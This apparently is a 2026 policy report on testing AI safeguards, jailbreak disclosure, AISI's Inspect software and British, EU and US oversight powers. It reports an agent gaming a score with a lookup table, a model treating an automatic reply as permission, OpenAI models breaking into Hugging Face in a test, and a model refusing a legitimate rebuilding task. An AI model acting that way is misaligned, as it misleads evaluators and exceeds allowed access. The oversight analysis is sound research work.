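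Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, a joint study by AISI and SecureBio, gave four coding agents 12 hours on a single mid-range graphics processor. The agents had no internet access. They received training data and either the abstract of a paper or the whole paper, and had to build and train a tool that did the same job as the one it described. The researchers chose three tools:

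- ProteinMPNN, which designs an amino-acid sequence to fit a given protein shape.
- RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. The agents had to reproduce only one of its simpler functions.
- A closed-source tool for designing molecules, which the researchers did not name.

Each agent made three attempts in each condition, for a total of 72. The researchers scored a rebuilt tool on one main measure, as a percentage of the original's score. These are the averages for agents that had the whole paper:

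| Agent | ProteinMPNN | Closed molecule tool | RFdiffusion3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 109.5% | 100.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.6%, by copying |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 76.7% | 99.9% | 18.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the last column is misleading because the model built a lookup table of known protein structures, not a tool that could generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but almost all of its proteins lacked a common structural feature that appeared in 98 of 100 proteins from the original RFdiffusion3. Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that no agent had clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3.

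The agents were trying to raise a single score, while the original designers had many aims, so a score above 100% does not mean that an agent built a better tool. But ProteinMPNN's published code reached only 89% when the researchers ran it under the same limits, so three of the four agents, working from a description, did at least as well as a person could have done with the code. An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool.

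Publishing less about the method gave little protection. On ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the whole paper. On the molecule tool, having the whole paper made almost no difference. Some agents may have remembered details from training. An automated check found possible signs of this in 24 attempts, 17 of them on ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools. A tool new to the agents might therefore be harder to rebuild than these results suggest.

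Three tools are too few to establish a general rule, and the most complex one was not recreated. The developer of a similarly complex tool can still gain some time by restricting access. For a simpler tool, keeping the code private may achieve very little if the description and training data are both available.

The researchers supplied the data in every attempt, so data is the obvious thing to protect next. The filtering study supports this, because training on other viruses did not make models good at a family they had not seen. Nobody can withdraw the protein data that is already public, so controls would have to concentrate on new data. Most of the laboratories and databases that hold new data are not AI developers.

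The experiment also matters to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because their agents did the rebuilding. The researchers tried to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. Blocking such work everywhere would seriously hinder research, because scientists have good reasons to rebuild one another's tools, such as checking published results.

### Inspect

The agents in that experiment ran on Inspect, which AISI released to the public in spring 2024. Inspect gives a model a task and tools, such as a program that runs its code. It returns each tool's output to the model for its next step and records the whole exchange. It can also use a second model to grade the answers. Muthupandiyan and colleagues used Inspect to run all four agents in the same way, then searched the records for signs of memorised code with a companion program, Inspect Scout.

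Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has gradually added to the software. It released dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024 and a set of tools for isolating agents in August 2025. Another free program, optstop, stops testing where the estimate is already precise and uses the remaining computing time where it is not. In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook that explains how its testing systems fit together. It wrote the playbook for readers ranging from a researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation that wants to build its own version of AISI.

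Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, use Inspect. They think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, testing firms and AI companies if the government keeps paying for its upkeep. New testing firms would save the cost of writing their own software. British firms might have an advantage because they could work with the team that develops Inspect and hire people who already know it.

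The main benefit for safeguards is that a developer can run a public test on its own model months before any institute sees it. Two teams that use the same software can also compare results without first checking whether their programs counted success differently.

Sharing software also spreads its quirks. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often treated an automatic reply as permission, and that reply was one of Inspect's defaults. An evaluator who leaves the default in place could get the same effect without noticing. The records help because they show exactly what the model received before it acted.

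### Guidance that nobody has to follow

On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute set out the technical practices and controls that it thought frontier developers most urgently needed. This was part of the Prime Minister's promise, made at the United Nations three weeks earlier, to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to develop good practice with companies first, which could later become the basis for formal technical standards.

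Unlike the institute's earlier principles for evaluating safeguards, the guidance focuses on the period before release. The institute argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the usual ways of managing risk, and that dangers were now appearing while companies were still developing their models. The summer's accidents are examples of this. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so no safeguard on a public chatbot could have stopped them.

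Monitoring is one area where the AI Security Institute thinks agreed practice would help. But according to its *Technical primer* (December 2026), many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful may become less effective as AI develops. Detailed rules written now could soon require companies to use a method that no longer works.

No developer appears to have announced adopting the October guidance, although two months is a short time for a company to change how it trains models. OpenAI had already moved in a similar direction. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards,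 operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

OpenAI published these guidelines two weeks before the institute's, so they can't be an example of a developer adopting the institute's guidance. OpenAI's use of the term "safety case" doesn't prove that it was following AISI either. AISI has promoted safety cases since 2024, but other safety-critical industries used them first, and OpenAI refers to aviation and nuclear power. The company and the institute may have reacted to the same accidents. Their agreement could still affect other developers, who will find it harder to dismiss a practice as unrealistic when a leading competitor recommends it for its own use.

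Earlier commitments show how much expectations can change what developers do without a law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. They included smaller developers such as Magic and Naver as well as the largest ones, but at least eight of the 20 had still not published a policy. Every policy that METR had studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, so companies had settled on a common form quite quickly. They made this promise at a summit organised by governments, with much more publicity than a technical blog post is likely to get.

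The international network of institutes (NAAIMES) is trying to create common expectations for testing. According to the AI Security Institute, it completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul with industry leaders and civil society groups. The document will be of limited help to someone building a safeguard because it omits red teaming of safeguards and even automated tests of refusals (NAAIMES, 2026). It also omits tests of AI agents, for which it refers readers to other guidance, including some from NIST. The members began with tests that were probably the easiest to agree on.

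### Telling the developer before the public

Publishing a weakness in a developer's safeguards helps the developer fix it, but criminals may exploit it first. Computer security researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the company time to repair it and then publish.

A recent test by a private organisation shows how this can work for an AI model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its testers received early access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. An early version of the model, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and the public account appeared on 2 December. That account named the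 company and described the failure, but it gave attackers little useful information because versions with the full safeguards had refused the requests throughout.

People without such a relationship may not know whom to tell. In September 2025 the NCSC and AISI published joint advice on programmes that invite the public to report ways round AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies recommended that a company define clearly what counts as a success, so that participants know what to look for. The company should also review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before opening the programme. Each report should have a unique identifier and be easy for engineers to reproduce.

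The NCSC and AISI also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that a company needs sound basic security before it starts. A programme brings good publicity but no protection if the company has nobody to read the reports. The NCSC and AISI left several harder questions open, including how to reward participants, how public a programme should be, how to judge the severity of a weakness without knowing where customers will use the model, and how companies could cooperate on an attack that works against several of their models.

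Many of these difficulties remained a year later. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks required a confidentiality agreement that could stop a researcher from discussing a flaw even after the company had fixed it. A researcher might also be unable to warn another company whose model had the same flaw.

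Barton-Cooper had a worse experience with xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In October 2025 he e-mailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks as part of their work, so they would benefit from more freedom to publish. Google rejects their general approach, arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines, and prefers users to report bad answers through the product. But a researcher can't use a button for reporting one offensive answer to explain a method that works on hundreds of requests. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that enable hacking suggests that a more open system is practical. It requires no confidentiality agreement, lets researchers warn other companies, and allows them to publish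 once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

The paper proposes an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and tell every affected developer at once, with publication after a limited delay. Computer security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. A government institute could do part of this job, since it already has secure systems and contacts at the largest companies. It would need permission to tell one company about another's weaknesses, which its confidentiality agreements may not give it.

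AISI also told the developers of leading classifiers about its own automated attack on them before publishing it in February 2026.

Delaying publication helps little when developers cannot fix the problem. Waiting another three months to publish the October study would not have made the filtered protein models safer, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion could be dangerous but thought developers and governments needed to know it before relying on filtering again. They published the finding and withheld the trained models, the removed data and the code they had used to restore the lost ability. The finding alone is enough for a developer to decide what to do, but someone who wants to misuse a model would have to repeat much of the work.

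Muthupandiyan and colleagues withheld the molecule tool's name for a different reason, commercial sensitivity. They also left out its publication date, in case readers used it to identify the tool. This protects a company that might otherwise lose customers, but those customers would presumably want to know that an agent can imitate part of the product for about $13.

### Named and unnamed results

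AISI names the model in much of its work on capabilities and conduct, including separate accounts of o1, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and Astra. It more often leaves the name out when it reports how strong a company's defences are. In July 2026, for instance, it described what its staff had learned from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also did not identify two systems it discussed, one of which took ten minutes to jailbreak and the other seven hours.

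There is a good security reason for the difference. Criminals can learn where to try first from a report that a particular product has a weak monitor, but they get much less help from a report that a model is good at hacking. Anonymity also makes it easier for a company to let testers examine systems that customers never see. For some purposes the name hardly matters. For example, a government can use combined results for 30 systems to learn whether models in general are getting better at biology.

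Developers are less likely to act on a result that doesn't name the developer concerned. A company that reads about a weak monitor can assume it belongs to a competitor. Outside researchers can't check the result or learn later whether anyone fixed the problem. Leaving out names can also make a result ambiguous, as it did with the two jailbreak times in the *Trends Report*.

Naming a company in published results seems somewhat less likely to end its cooperation than feared. AISI published unflattering results about Astra in September 2026 and Mythos 5 in October, naming both, yet by early December it had tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic with safeguards switched off. Both companies may have agreed to the publication beforehand, and neither result exposed a defence that criminals could immediately attack, so they might have reacted worse to a named report on a broken classifier.

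SecureBio's test suggests a reasonable compromise, in which an institute withholds the developer's name until the weakness is fixed and then publishes it. If a company refuses, the institute could give it a permanent code name so that readers could still follow its safeguards from year to year. The public now learns about many weaknesses in named companies' safeguards from the companies themselves, as when OpenAI disclosed AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so the companies decide how much to say and when.

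## Why developers act on findings, and whether voluntary cooperation is enough

A company that can choose how much to disclose about a weakness can usually also choose whether to fix it. OpenAI has fixed many of the jailbreaks AISI reported, although no British law requires it to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and the companies had their own reasons for wanting to know about them.

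### What a company gains from a repair

The institutes give companies free expert work. CAISI, for example, gave OpenAI a working attack on ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own engineers had not produced. But free help explains only why a company listens. Anthropic could have cheaply blocked the one universal jailbreak that government testers had found in its classifiers, but it restructured the safeguard instead, so it must have had other reasons to spend the money.

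One possible reason developers act on findings is commercial pressure, which helps an institute that reports a security hole but may work against one that asks for stricter refusals. The ChatGPT Agent flaw put OpenAI's own customers in danger. With a jailbreak for biological weapons, the customer is the attacker, and the people in danger may never have used the product. Honest customers notice the fix mainly when it blocks their harmless requests, which the stricter safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra did more often.

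A company may still protect strangers for the sake of its reputation if the public can find out when it fails to. Before AISI published unflattering results about the behavior of Astra and Mythos 5, OpenAI had reported some of them itself and Anthropic had helped with the investigation, but neither company announced a new safeguard in response to the results. The prospect of publicity may have made the companies more open, but there is no public evidence that it changed a product. That prospect should have even less effect on weak safeguards, because AISI often doesn't name the developer when it reports on them.

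Fear of regulation is harder to document, because companies don't announce that they fixed a flaw to avoid legislation. A distant threat of regulation seems to have little effect. Many of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety policy had not done so more than a year later. The threat was closer by September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems over the summer, and six companies then signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. They may have hoped to prevent a law. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the text allows the commitments to be turned into legislation later, so a company that wanted a law could also have signed.

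Governments that can act on a finding have the most visible effect. In June 2026, the US government responded with export controls after Amazon researchers jailbroke Fable 5. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier and returned the model to the market. Anthropic considered the weakness minor. If the company was right, the government got a quick repair, but the problem did not justify taking the model away from everyone.

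### Findings that did not stop a release

There is no well-documented case of a developer ignoring an institute's finding. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it sounds, because the companies and the institutes decide what the public learns.

More often, developers fix only part of the problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks like those it had already reported, and launched GPT-5.5 before AISI could check the final safeguards. OpenAI responded to the findings in both cases, but it also decided for everyone how much remaining risk was acceptable. It may have judged correctly, since GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but AISI could not have delayed either launch if it had disagreed.

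Companies can also avoid findings by withholding their models, and then they never have to explain why they did not fix a weakness. Before the 2024 general election, the Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The MPs thought this broke an agreement from the 2023 summit and asked the next government to identify the companies responsible, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

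### The Commons committee's case for legal powers

In October 2026 another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, began an inquiry into AI safety. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials.

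In its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but found voluntary cooperation insufficient because it does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an accident, or that anyone will act when a public body and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no legal power to obtain models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

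These powers depend on one another. Suppose AISI believes that a new model would let a beginner shut down a hospital's network, and the company disagrees. Without a right of access, AISI might never have seen the model. If it has only the tests and versions the company chose to share, it may be unable to show a minister that the company's safety claims are wrong. And if nobody can stop the release, the company can launch the model even after AISI proves its case.

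A power to stop also needs a rule about when to use it. The first gap on the committee's list is that Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Defining them will be difficult because people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, as the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) points out. The committee says the government should decide and answer to Parliament for its decision. The minister would still need a threshold to apply, and AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards don't supply one.

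The committee also sees a possible need for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reached a similar view for a different reason. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, which often know less about the risks and have fewer means of preventing them. This objection is especially strong for safeguards, because a hospital that buys access to a chatbot can't retrain the chatbot's safety classifier.

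The government does not appear to have replied formally to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked in a letter published by the House of Commons whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. She also asked what requirements there were to report such incidents. Later that month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

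The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more definite on 6 December, telling the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

### What Britain could lose by compulsion

Reynolds mainly worries that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law. Foreign companies make these models, and he said that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

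Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The strength of this argument depends on what the law would require. OpenAI and Anthropic already give AISI unreleased models, so a legal duty to do so would add little burden, and they would be unlikely to abandon British customers over it. A power to block a launch could be a much greater burden, and they might respond by releasing models in Britain months late or leaving out the most capable ones.

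But voluntary cooperation did not protect Britain's access either. In September 2026, AISI lost early access to some of Anthropic's models after the White House asked American companies to hold them back. Britain had no law requiring access at the time, and such a law could not have overruled the White House's request. It would have forced Anthropic to choose between angering its own government and breaking the law in a smaller market.

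The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement of AI development. She compared it with safety assessment in aviation and medicine and wanted it to cover open-weight models too, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She put global spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year and AISI's funding at £80 million. Her position may be compatible with Reynolds's, because an industry can adopt a norm without a statute. But the refusals of access in 2024 suggest that norms have the least effect on the companies that most need them.

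The government hopes to avoid the choice through an international agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the possibility of introducing protections at home before the negotiations end. If the United States and China both joined, companies would have no obvious place to move to avoid testing, which would remove most of Reynolds's objection. However, the US government currently prefers to let companies police themselves, and companies will keep releasing models during the talks.

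Compulsion could also make companies less willing to volunteer information, such as the known weaknesses that Anthropic disclosed to government testers. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can hardly require engineers to mention which parts of a classifier worry them. If AISI could ban the product, the company's lawyers might want to review engineers' messages before AISI sees them.

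One solution is to give a separate regulator the power to stop a release and leave AISI as a tester. This would help only if the company knew which findings AISI had to pass on. If AISI passed on everything, the company's engineers would have as much reason to keep quiet as if AISI could stop the release itself. If it passed on nothing, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew had a dangerous flaw. A published severity threshold for passing on findings would be a reasonable compromise, although developers had no common scale for rating jailbreaks in summer 2026.

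The objection about speed is weaker, because a law could guarantee testers a minimum period with the model without changing how safeguards are repaired. OpenAI and AISI could attack and repair a safeguard several times in a month because nobody had to issue a formal notice, and it would be foolish to replace that process with hearings. Outside evaluators now sometimes get as little as five days before a launch. A guaranteed month would slow the company and give the testers time to check its repairs.

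A narrow legal duty to give AISI access to models therefore looks easier to defend than a power to stop releases. It would add little burden for companies that already cooperate, and it would also apply to those that refuse. But companies might come to treat the legal minimum as the most they should offer. AISI would then get ordinary test versions from companies that had refused access, but cooperative companies might stop sharing prototypes.

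### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has given a public body several of the powers that Britain lacks. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer complies, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

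The Act allowed the Commission to begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties concern uses such as screening job applicants. The reported delay does not cover the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so those powers appear to be in force, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

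Four months is too short to tell whether companies will be as open with the Commission, which can fine them, as they have been with AISI. The Commission's powers are also designed mainly for models on the European market, and give it no obvious way to get unfinished classifiers like those AISI and CAISI tested in 2025, which developers could still easily redesign. The Commission is better placed than AISI to deal with a company that refuses to fix a released model, but AISI probably has a better chance of finding the flaw before anyone can exploit it.

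Even if every developer keeps selling in Europe, this will not fully answer Reynolds, because the EU is a much larger market than Britain and a company would lose far more by leaving it.

### The American framework and the export controls

The United States has no law requiring frontier developers to submit their models for testing, but its government has more influence over the leading developers because they are American. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

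Events that month looked more like licensing. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Applicants in an ordinary licensing system know the conditions, but the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

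Export controls are a poor substitute for a safeguard standard because they restrict foreign access to sensitive technology but don't specify how hard a model must be to jailbreak. After June, Anthropic knew only that one jailbreak had been serious enough for it to lose its product for almost three weeks. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should block more than necessary and be careful about what they report.

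Anthropic did not become more secretive. When its models returned, it promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for testing. This is evidence against the claim that compulsion destroys candour, but it is hard to know how freely Anthropic made these promises to a government that had just taken its models off the market.

The administration has some reason for secrecy, because published test questions could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Unwritten rules are also easier to change when a new danger appears. But the government could publish its thresholds, timetable and a way to appeal without revealing the questions. AISI already describes its private biology and chemistry tests without revealing the questions.

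In October, U.S. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the Trump administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wanted agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats, including a model's ability to escape a sandbox.

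### Auditors hired by the companies

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other people's systems.
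2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026), but it creates no legal obligation. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft, which has agreements with both AISI and the American institute, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

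The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts on time may also have to wait a month for the company to write the standards it will be judged against.

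The company will also hire the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason not to find anything that would delay a launch. The fourth layer offers real protection by putting the findings before independent directors as well as the managers who want to release the model. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow common standards, and regulators can punish them for ignoring those standards. The accord provides no equivalent. CAISSI could fill part of the gap by repeating a sample of each auditor's tests, but it has no role in any of the four layers.

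The President's Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that agreed the deadlines with the companies, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It has still told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The companies have reason to take the warning seriously, because what happened to Anthropic in June showed them that the government can hurt them. However, they don't know exactly which failures would lead the government to act against them.

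The table compares what public bodies could do in December 2026.

| Power | Britain | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test a model before release | With the company's agreement | No routine testing before sale | Voluntary framework, up to 30 days |
| Check the company's safety claims | With the company's agreement | Evaluation by the AI Office, with fines for refusing access | CAISSI by agreement, and auditors whom the company hires |
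| Stop or withdraw a model | No dedicated power | Order to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines | No dedicated power, but export controls in June 2026 |

### Independence from companies

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the body meant to oversee it. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned the government to guard against capture and called for stronger governance and transparency measures that would cover the institute. Staff who come from the companies, or hope to join them, also increase this risk.

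AISI named Astra and Mythos 5, which suggests that the companies have not captured it. But when AISI leaves out the name of a company with weak defences, outsiders can't tell whether it is trying to protect the public from criminals or to spare the company embarrassment, because the report would be the same in either case.

A legal right of access would help because AISI would no longer have to stay on good terms with a company to do its job. Reynolds's argument about losing models omits this benefit. But an institute with legal powers may need more support from ministers, who write the rules and can change them.

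OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests the company doesn't expect the centre to harm it. OpenAI may value the free expertise, or it may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator that could fine it.

### Independence from politicians

Critics of CAISSI's relationship with the White House have the opposite worry, that politicians could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026, carrying an Associated Press report). The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Others think that being closer to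 the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

An institute can work close to a country's leader and still be independent. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office and wrote directly to the Prime Minister in November. This closeness can help when hospitals or the security services need to act quickly on a finding. A better test of independence is whether an institute can publish something that its government or a favoured company would rather keep quiet.

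CAISSI is in a worse position by that test. According to ABC News, it has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. It still publishes some work on methods, such as its November draft on uplift studies, but a paper on how to run an experiment is unlikely to embarrass a developer. The centre may have security reasons for withholding results about dangerous models, but it could still say whether it had tested a model, or report a weakness after the developer had repaired it.

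The centre's leaders also have little job security. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Anyone in that job would need unusual courage to publish a result that contradicted the White House.

The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test vehicles, share the data with the public and set national standards. A carmaker can't suppress a bad result by threatening to withhold cars, because testers can buy them from a dealer. An institute that wants to test an unreleased AI model has to get access from the developer.

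Legislators could give an institute's director a fixed term and require the institute to publish its findings once a company has had time to fix the problems. Burnham's office published AISI's November letter the day after AISI sent it, but without such a requirement, a later prime minister could keep the next letter private.
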